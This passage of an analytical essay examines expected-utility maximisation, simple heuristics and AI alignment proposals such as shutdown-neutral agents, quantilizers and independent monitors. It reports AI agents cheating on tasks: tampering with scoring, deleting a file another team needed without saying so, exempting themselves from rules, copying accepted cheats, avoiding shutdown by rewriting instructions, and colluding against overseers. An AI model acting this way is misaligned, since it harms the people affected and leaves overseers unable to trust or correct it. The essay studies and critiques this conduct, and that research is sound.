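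In 1999 Gigerenzer and two colleagues reported a test of two methods on 20 real-world problems, such as predicting which of two schools has the higher drop-out rate. Their rule, "take the best", goes through the clues in order of reliability and stops at the first one that distinguishes the two options. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, weighs all the clues together. On the data used to fit them, regression was right 77 per cent of the time and the simple rule 75 per cent. On new data, regression fell to 68 per cent and the simple rule only to 71 per cent.

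The textbook method for choosing investments estimates each asset's average return, how much that return varies and how the assets move together, then calculates the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk. The simplest alternative is to split the money equally among the assets. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 optimising methods with equal splitting on seven sets of data and found that none of the 14 was consistently better.

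They measured performance partly by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. For a set of American industry sectors, the best portfolio chosen with hindsight had a monthly ratio of about 0.38. Equal splitting achieved 0.19, and the textbook method, using only the data available at the time, achieved 0.08.

A small example shows how optimisation can do so badly. Suppose two shares move independently, and each has a true average return of 0.8 per cent a month above the safe rate, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. The best portfolio is half of each. An investor who doesn't know this estimates the average returns from the past 60 months. Each estimate has a standard error of 5/√60, or about 0.65 percentage points, so one share might easily appear to return 1.3 per cent and the other 0.3. If the investor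 knows the risks are equal, the textbook formula divides the money in proportion to these estimates and puts 1.3/1.6, or 81 per cent, into the first share.

| Portfolio | True average return | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0.23 |
| "Optimised" split | 0.8% | 4.2% | 0.19 |

The optimiser has taken on more risk for no extra return. If returns are normally distributed, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 27 per cent of the time. DeMiguel and his colleagues calculated that an investor would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data for 25 assets, and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50, for the textbook method to beat equal splitting.

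Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that the problem was estimating returns from such short periods. With longer records, or even simple but plausible assumptions about returns, they found that optimised portfolios usually did better than equally weighted ones. This leaves a narrower case against optimisation, which is that optimising on poor estimates can be worse than not optimising, and the person doing it may not know how poor the estimates are.

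A defender of expected utility can also reply that choosing a quick rule can itself maximise expected utility. If careful analysis leads to a decision worth 95 but takes time and effort worth 10, a quick rule that leads to a decision worth 90 is better by 5. Good had this sort of trade-off in mind when he warned that a reasoner must allow for the effort of thinking. Similarly, an investor who initially believed that the two shares were much alike would give little weight to 60 months of data and stay close to an equal split.

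This reply succeeds in defending expected utility as a standard, since the theory doesn't require an agent to trust bad estimates. It is less useful as advice, because expected utility can explain why a simple rule was a good choice without being much help in finding it. Working out whether to calculate also takes effort, so at some point the reasoner must stop without having calculated whether to stop. Several of the 14 methods that DeMiguel and his colleagues tested were designed to allow for estimation errors, but these didn't consistently beat equal splitting either.

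Splitting money equally is itself a very easy calculation, so this evidence doesn't show that judgement is better than calculation. When researchers compare expert judgement directly with formulas, the experts usually do no better and often do worse. In a 2000 review of 136 studies of medical and psychological predictions, William Grove and colleagues found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The experts were substantially more accurate in at most 16 per cent of the studies.

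The psychologist Paul Meehl, who began this line of research in the 1950s, also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs. A person needs judgement to recognise that this fact matters and that many other unusual facts about him don't.

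Judgement is often a poor substitute for maximising when the goal is clear, the cases are alike and there is plenty of data. But people also use judgement to decide what the goal should be and whether a formula fits a particular case, and they have nothing definite to maximise until they have decided both.

### What an instruction leaves unsaid

Thorstad quotes an example of an optimiser without contextual judgement from *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People ask a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the biomedical literature and identified millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has induced tumours in every living person, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds.

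The system followed its instruction literally. Nobody told it not to give people cancer, because nobody thought they had to. A short instruction leaves out nearly everything its author wants, and someone has to fill in the rest. A maximiser whose utility function included everything people cared about would not have given them cancer, so the example is not an objection to maximising as such.

Thorstad lists some real cases on a smaller scale. One agent was rewarded for reducing the number of tomatoes it could see that needed water, so it put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but was rewarded according to the height of the red block, so it turned the red block on its end.

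Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language models are much less prone to this kind of mistake. The tomato-watering agent had no information about tomatoes except its reward. A language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, so people can give it a goal in ordinary words and expect it to account for what the words leave unsaid. GPT-4o refused the monstrous plan from Russell's example when Thorstad asked about it. Its answer treated saving lives and ending suffering as the point of curing cancer.

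This is a good answer to Russell's example as he wrote it. A system able to read the entire biomedical literature would almost certainly realise that patients do not want tumours. But the answer also requires the system to act on this understanding.

### Understanding without compliance

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. The company tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. The results for seven of them were as follows:

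| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. The harm is trivial compared with Russell's tumours, but the mistake is of the same kind, because the agent followed the request literally and harmed people whom the request didn't mention.

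The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the difference between 1 and 50 per cent is far too large to be chance. The lowest rates are encouraging evidence that developers can train capable agents to respect the purpose of a task, though the highest rates show that fluency in human language does not guarantee this.

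Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) make it less likely that high rates of cheating come from models misunderstanding what people want. AISI did not prompt the models to cheat, and it counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the scope of its task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models did so. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Another, Claude Mythos Preview, recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

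Clearer instructions can reduce cheating without eliminating it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on security exercises with increasingly strict warnings against cheating. The strictest included a list of prohibited behaviour and a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33 to 8.5 per cent, though four models cheated more than before. Uncertainty about the rules may explain some of the original cheating, but it can't explain what remained.

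Sensitivity to context can even make an agent's behaviour worse. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The cheating also carried over to new problems on which agents could see no earlier submissions, where 70 per cent of those that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen nothing.

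These agents had noticed how others were behaving in their situation, which was relevant. A new employee also learns from colleagues which rules matter, and this is usually sensible, but good judgement includes recognising when the colleagues are wrong.

### How developers treat judgement

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, to rely more on their judgement rather than respond to such failures with more detailed rules. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can "exercise good judgment" in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

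The new version of the Model Spec drops much of the old guidance on style and adds a subsection called "consider context carefully". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this subsection covers how earlier conversations and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is care, and this includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected. An agent that followed this guidance would have asked who was using the 9,100-megabyte file.

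Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, and it includes in good values the practical wisdom to apply them in real situations. It worries about what a model would learn from following a rule where the rule does no good. For example, a model that always had to recommend professional help when someone mentioned their feelings, even when this was not in the person's interest, might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping.

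Neither company treats contextual judgement as wasted effort that a more capable system would do without. OpenAI argues that judgement matters more as models become more capable, because they take more consequential actions in circumstances nobody foresaw. Both companies also have a commercial reason to want it, since customers have little use for an assistant that needs instructions for every situation.

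These documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec and says it is exploring new training methods, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec could teach judgement better. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he complains that in many of the new examples several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples don't show what to do when considerations conflict. If Aristotle was right that people acquire practical wisdom from experience of particular cases, the difficult cases are the most important ones to show a model.

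Both companies also limit how far a model may rely on its own judgement. OpenAI sets firm safety boundaries, and Anthropic's constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make biological weapons. Anthropic accepts that, compared with judgement, rules make a model more predictable, make violations easier to identify, and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away. A model that can see why a rule usually makes sense can also construct a reason why the present case is an exception, as Claude Mythos Preview did.

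## Models of advanced AI that drop an assumption

Absolute prohibitions like Anthropic's do not fit standard expected utility theory, because no benefit can outweigh them. Most technical research on aligning AI with human values relies on that theory anyway. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much this research relies on it.

The researchers chose four influential papers on training AI with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. After sorting these by number of citations and discarding any that mentioned "value alignment" only in passing, they kept 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it treats values as measurable and whose values it means.

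Of the papers reviewed, 87 per cent used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, and 82 per cent treated preferences as a stand-in for values. About 79 per cent neither defined nor described values.

The 87 per cent figure partly reflects how the papers were sampled. Training on human feedback usually means fitting a numerical reward to people's choices, which Smart and colleagues count as utility maximisation, and papers that cite the four starting papers are likely to use the same method. The answers also depended on the reader. Readers agreed about utility maximisation 84 per cent of the time, about whether a paper defined values 75 per cent of the time, and about whether its account of values was "thin" or "thick" only 53 per cent of the time. The researchers report average agreement of around 85 per cent, but the 15 figures they list average about 70 per cent.

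The sample ends in 2024 and concerns human values, not superintelligence. It shows what researchers assume when they train AI systems, but it doesn't show that the systems become maximisers. Smart and colleagues suggest that training may explain why Mazeika and colleagues found consistent preferences in large language models. Training can be only part of the explanation, since smaller models are trained similarly and were less consistent.

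Some researchers have described advanced AI without one or more of these assumptions. Each proposal has to account for the possibility that competition, training or self-modification would turn the system into a maximiser.

### Agents that are neutral about shutdown

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run lasts until someone shuts the agent down. An agent trained this way that wanted paperclips would prefer a one-day run with five paperclips to a one-day run with four, but would have no preference between a one-day run with five and a two-day run with a million.

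Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always picks it, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. He argues that this does not mean his agents would resist shutdown at random, because a competent agent never chooses between a run that is certainly short and one that is certainly long. Whatever the agent does, he argues, it should think that either length is possible.

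In his example, a paperclip-making agent can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it:

| Choice | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether the run is short or long, so it allows shutdown. He calls this neutrality, and argues that it follows from a principle most people would accept. For example, if an ice-cream shop spins a wheel to choose your flavour and you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the owner to bias the wheel.

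Resisting shutdown nearly always uses some time, energy or computing power, so a neutral agent should nearly always allow shutdown, even if its goals are bad. Thornley therefore offers neutrality as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to give an agent good goals and to make it averse to resisting shutdown.

Thornley acknowledges exceptions. An agent might build its factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site was convenient, though several buttons could guard against this. A harder case is an agent that would take surviving an attempt at resistance as evidence of its own power. If it expected to make ten paperclips after such a success instead of two, resisting would look better for long runs, and neutrality would no longer rule it out. Thornley replies that surviving a low-effort attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make little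 effort and would probably fail. This is not very reassuring for software, because an attempt that takes almost no effort can succeed. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models avoided shutdown by rewriting or circumventing the instruction that would have caused it.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a team that includes Thornley, tested a way to train such agents. The agent plays the same small game repeatedly, collecting coins, and can press a button that delays its shutdown. Its reward for a coin is

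reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (value of coin / most it could collect in a run of that length)

Here i is the number of the current round, a is the number of earlier rounds that had the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the first three rounds were long. A fourth long round multiplies the reward by 0.85, while a short one multiplies it by 1.17. The agent cannot remember earlier rounds, so it can't alternate between the two lengths. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible in the time it has.

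The method worked in these games. In 1,000 test problems, a small language model trained this way pressed the button and took the larger coin 436 times, and took the smaller coin without pressing it the other 564 times. An ordinarily trained version pressed the button every time. In separate tests on unfamiliar grids, agents trained this way scored 11 to 18 per cent higher than ordinary ones at collecting what was available in the game length they chose, perhaps because the randomness stopped them from memorising the training games.

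The evidence about resistance is much weaker. Cullen and colleagues gave the language models 100 scenarios with two options, one of which was to influence a human overseer to reduce oversight. The ordinary model chose that option 91 per cent of the time and the specially trained model 47 per cent. But choosing at random would give 50 per cent, and Thornley's theory predicts that a neutral agent would never choose it. The training may have taught the model to randomise but not to refuse to give anything up for a longer run. The researchers plan to test how their agents behave when the length of a run is uncertain.

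Thorstad objects that neutrality imposes a high "safety tax". If a coin worth 2 is available in a short run and one worth 100 in a long run, an ordinary agent collects 100 each time, while a neutral agent that picks the run's length at random averages 51. He compares the neutral agent's reasoning with the bad argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because you will be richer if you don't, whether or not you go to jail. That argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

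Thornley's reply to such comparisons is that the tax-dodger reasons badly because he would rather be free and poorer than rich and in jail, whereas the agent has no preference between run lengths. This defends the agent's consistency, but the agent's users may care a great deal whether it runs long enough to finish a job.

Thornley's fuller theory reduces this drawback. It describes an agent that maximises expected utility as if it could not affect its chance of shutdown, and such an agent can still invest. Suppose it can earn its user $1 today or $3 tomorrow. If it gives equal weight to running only today and running through tomorrow, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. But it would also invest if it had only a 1 per cent chance of still running tomorrow, even though investing would then earn an average of only 3 cents. Engineers could train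 it to give some run lengths less weight, but it would not adjust those weights when its chance of shutdown changed.

Self-modification threatens this design less than it first appears to. The policy that protects agents with preferential gaps from money pumps would protect this one too, and Petersen wrote *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* partly to defend Thornley's proposal on this point. If the agent copies itself, the copies will be neutral too. Thornley adds that building a non-neutral successor would probably require a new training process, which would give the agent its own alignment problem. That obstacle is shrinking, because AI systems already do much of the work of developing new models. Competition threatens the design more, since customers may prefer the agent that collects 100 coins.

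### Orders that no gain can outweigh

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* keeps the aim of satisfying a person's preferences but drops the assumptions of completeness and continuity. It models an assistant that must infer a person's preferences from her choices and can act immediately, do nothing or defer to her.

If a person is perfectly rational, her AI assistant always does well to defer to her. If she sometimes makes mistakes, it will reliably defer only if it keeps track of how uncertain it is about her preferences. Deference becomes less reliable when she is forced to choose between options she can't compare, because she may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and the assistant will then underestimate how rational she is.

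For shutdown, the proposal gives obedience absolute priority through a *lexical* ordering. The agent first compares options by whether they obey the shutdown order and considers its task only to break ties, much as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters match, so no task can outweigh the order. If obeying instead added 1,000 to the agent's utility, the agent would disobey whenever finishing its task was worth more than 1,000.

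However, exact ties are rare when outcomes are uncertain. If one plan had a 99.9999 per cent chance of obeying the order and another a 99.9998 per cent chance, the agent would have to choose the first, even if that meant doing none of its work. Engineers could tell it to ignore tiny differences, but they would then have to decide how much risk of disobedience to accept. The paper also notes that a preference that depends on the person's latest instruction is hard to learn from data, and rewards in training are finite, so a system might learn only a strong preference for obeying.

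### Agents that stop short of the maximum

Satisficing, Simon's rule of taking the first option that is good enough, drops the assumption that an agent looks for the best means to its goal. But this standard doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent will choose. Armstrong pointed out in 2011 that a satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser, because a maximiser would almost certainly meet the satisficer's standard. A satisficer that wants only 32 paperclips might write a program that maximises paperclips if that were the easiest way to get them, so limiting how much an agent wants doesn't limit the side effects of its plan.

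Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in 2016 to deal with this problem. It starts with a set of plans that are usually safe, such as those a person might come up with, and the probability that the person would choose each one. It ranks the plans by expected utility, then picks at random from a top fraction, q, weighted by those probabilities. If q is 1 per cent, it picks from the best 1 per cent of the choices the person would make.

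The method comes with a guarantee. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was to begin with, so the expected harm can't rise by more than that factor either. Suppose one plan in a million would be catastrophic but would score higher than all the others. A maximiser would certainly choose it. The risks from a quantilizer, if each decision is independent, are as follows:

| Fraction it picks from | Risk per decision | Risk over 1,000 decisions |
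|---|---|---|
| All plans | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Top 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Top 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| Top 0.01% | 1 in 100 | More than 99.9% |

The guarantee also covers self-modification. A quantilizer might build a maximiser, but at most 1/q times as often as the person it imitates would. This limits the risk much better than satisficing does.

Improving a quantilizer's performance requires a smaller q, which raises the risk. A company whose system picks from the top 10 per cent of plans has a commercial reason to try the top 1 per cent, particularly if nothing has gone wrong yet. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the original collection of plans. If people would often choose a harmful plan, or if steps that are harmless separately do damage together, a quantilizer can increase the harm.

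Language models make quantilizers more practical than they were in 2016, because they can imitate human plans. If a developer samples 100 answers from a model and uses the one that scores highest, no rare answer becomes more than 100 times as likely. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent has much the same limit. But the limit holds only if the developer doesn't change the model, and developers also use reinforcement learning, which can change it over many rounds until it often produces answers that were once extremely rare.

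### Systems that fill a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the assumption that an AI system should maximise the satisfaction of anyone's preferences, partly because people's preferences come from values and reasons, and change with them. They think an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A teacher who gave pupils whatever marks they wanted would satisfy their preferences but be a bad teacher. Similarly, an AI assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, even if that means telling its user something unwelcome.

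They also want AI systems to stay local, like tools. A satellite navigation system, for instance, does not plan for the next driver. In 2024 they wrote that most existing AI systems were best thought of as tools, partly because the systems could not represent their own place in the world. That no longer describes leading agents such as those that broke out of OpenAI's test environment. Developers now have to find out whether a system that understands much about the world can still keep to its task.

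Giving the system a new goal for each request would not be enough, because it could still have an incentive to change what users ask for. Suppose an assistant scores 9 out of 10 on easy requests and 5 on hard ones, and cares about its total score. It gains 4 points whenever it talks a user into replacing a hard request with an easy one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapt Thornley's idea to remove this incentive. Their assistant would have complete preferences about how to handle any given series of requests but no preferences between series, so it would try to do each job well without steering the user towards another. They concede that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

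*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to institutions. A social media user wants meaningful connection, the platform measures this as daily use, and only quarterly revenue counts in the market. An AI system that did exactly what the platform wanted could still keep the user scrolling against her own interests.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which record why people care about something and try to separate values from cravings, fads and social pressure. For example, if two groups disagree about whether free speech matters more than content moderation, a preference ordering records only that they rank the two differently. A thick model would also record that one group thinks free speech helps people find the truth, while the other thinks harmful speech threatens people's dignity and safety. The groups could then discuss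 those reasons and perhaps find a rule that both accept. Written guidance such as OpenAI's Model Spec can also state reasons, but Edelman and colleagues think plain text has too little structure for a system to reason from it reliably.

In their own comparison of methods, Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The approach also requires someone to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues say it need not impose any particular vision of a good life, but a system that treats an evening of scrolling as a compulsion instead of a choice already relies on some view of how people should live.

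Training could undermine both proposals. Developers would probably convert judgements of how well a system followed its role into a score, then train the system to score highly. The system might learn to look like a good assistant to whoever was marking it. Better standards would not solve this, because the problem lies in how developers teach the standards and check that systems follow them.

Competition won't necessarily eliminate agents that don't maximise expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite research suggesting that such agents can survive in competitive markets and under natural selection. Customers also have reasons to want a system that stays within the limits of its job. The best models in Gray Swan's tests had low rates of cheating, which suggests that developers can build systems like this.

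### Intelligence spread over many systems

The engineer K. Eric Drexler dropped the assumption that superintelligence would be a single agent with lasting goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited job. To design a bridge, one service might propose plans, another calculate loads and a third look for faults, while engineers decided which plan to build. Together the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could, although none of them would have lasting goals. Drexler thought AI research could work this way too, with some services improving others, which is fairly close to how AI companies work today.

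Whether AI remains a set of services depends partly on what people want to buy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention Drexler's work as an example of how economic incentives could favour services over agents. But an agent that can carry out a whole project saves its user from connecting services and deciding what to do next, and companies now train and sell such agents. Giving agents limited jobs is not a complete safeguard either, because the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment were only trying to pass tests.

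In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question a different assumption, that highly capable AI would quickly gain great power. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They expect AI to spread slowly through most of the economy for similar reasons, which would give people time to control it with audits, monitoring and limits on what each system can access.

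Adoption has been much faster than this at AI companies such as Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that programmers can test their code and undo mistakes, while a hospital or power company has to be far more careful. This is a good reason to expect slower change in hospitals, but a weaker reason to rule out an intelligence explosion, which would begin inside AI companies.

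James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas accept that an intelligence explosion may happen but expect it to be social. In a 2026 essay, they argue that intelligence has always grown through groups, and that the next leap will come from people and many AI systems working together rather than from a single enormous mind. They want institutions that let AI systems check one another, as courts and auditors check people, instead of relying on each model to behave well.

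A group can still behave like a maximiser. A firm may pursue profit relentlessly even though most of its employees care more about other things, and competition may eliminate less profit-driven firms. AI systems might also cooperate against the people who are supposed to control them, as OpenAI's agents did when they worked together to cheat.

The best answer is to make the systems that check one another as independent as possible. If five monitors each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only one attack in 100,000 will get past all five, compared with one in ten if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot. Using models from different companies would help, though many learn from similar data and may share weaknesses. It would also help to keep the monitors from seeing one another's decisions, since the agents in Vaid's experiments copied one another's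 cheating.
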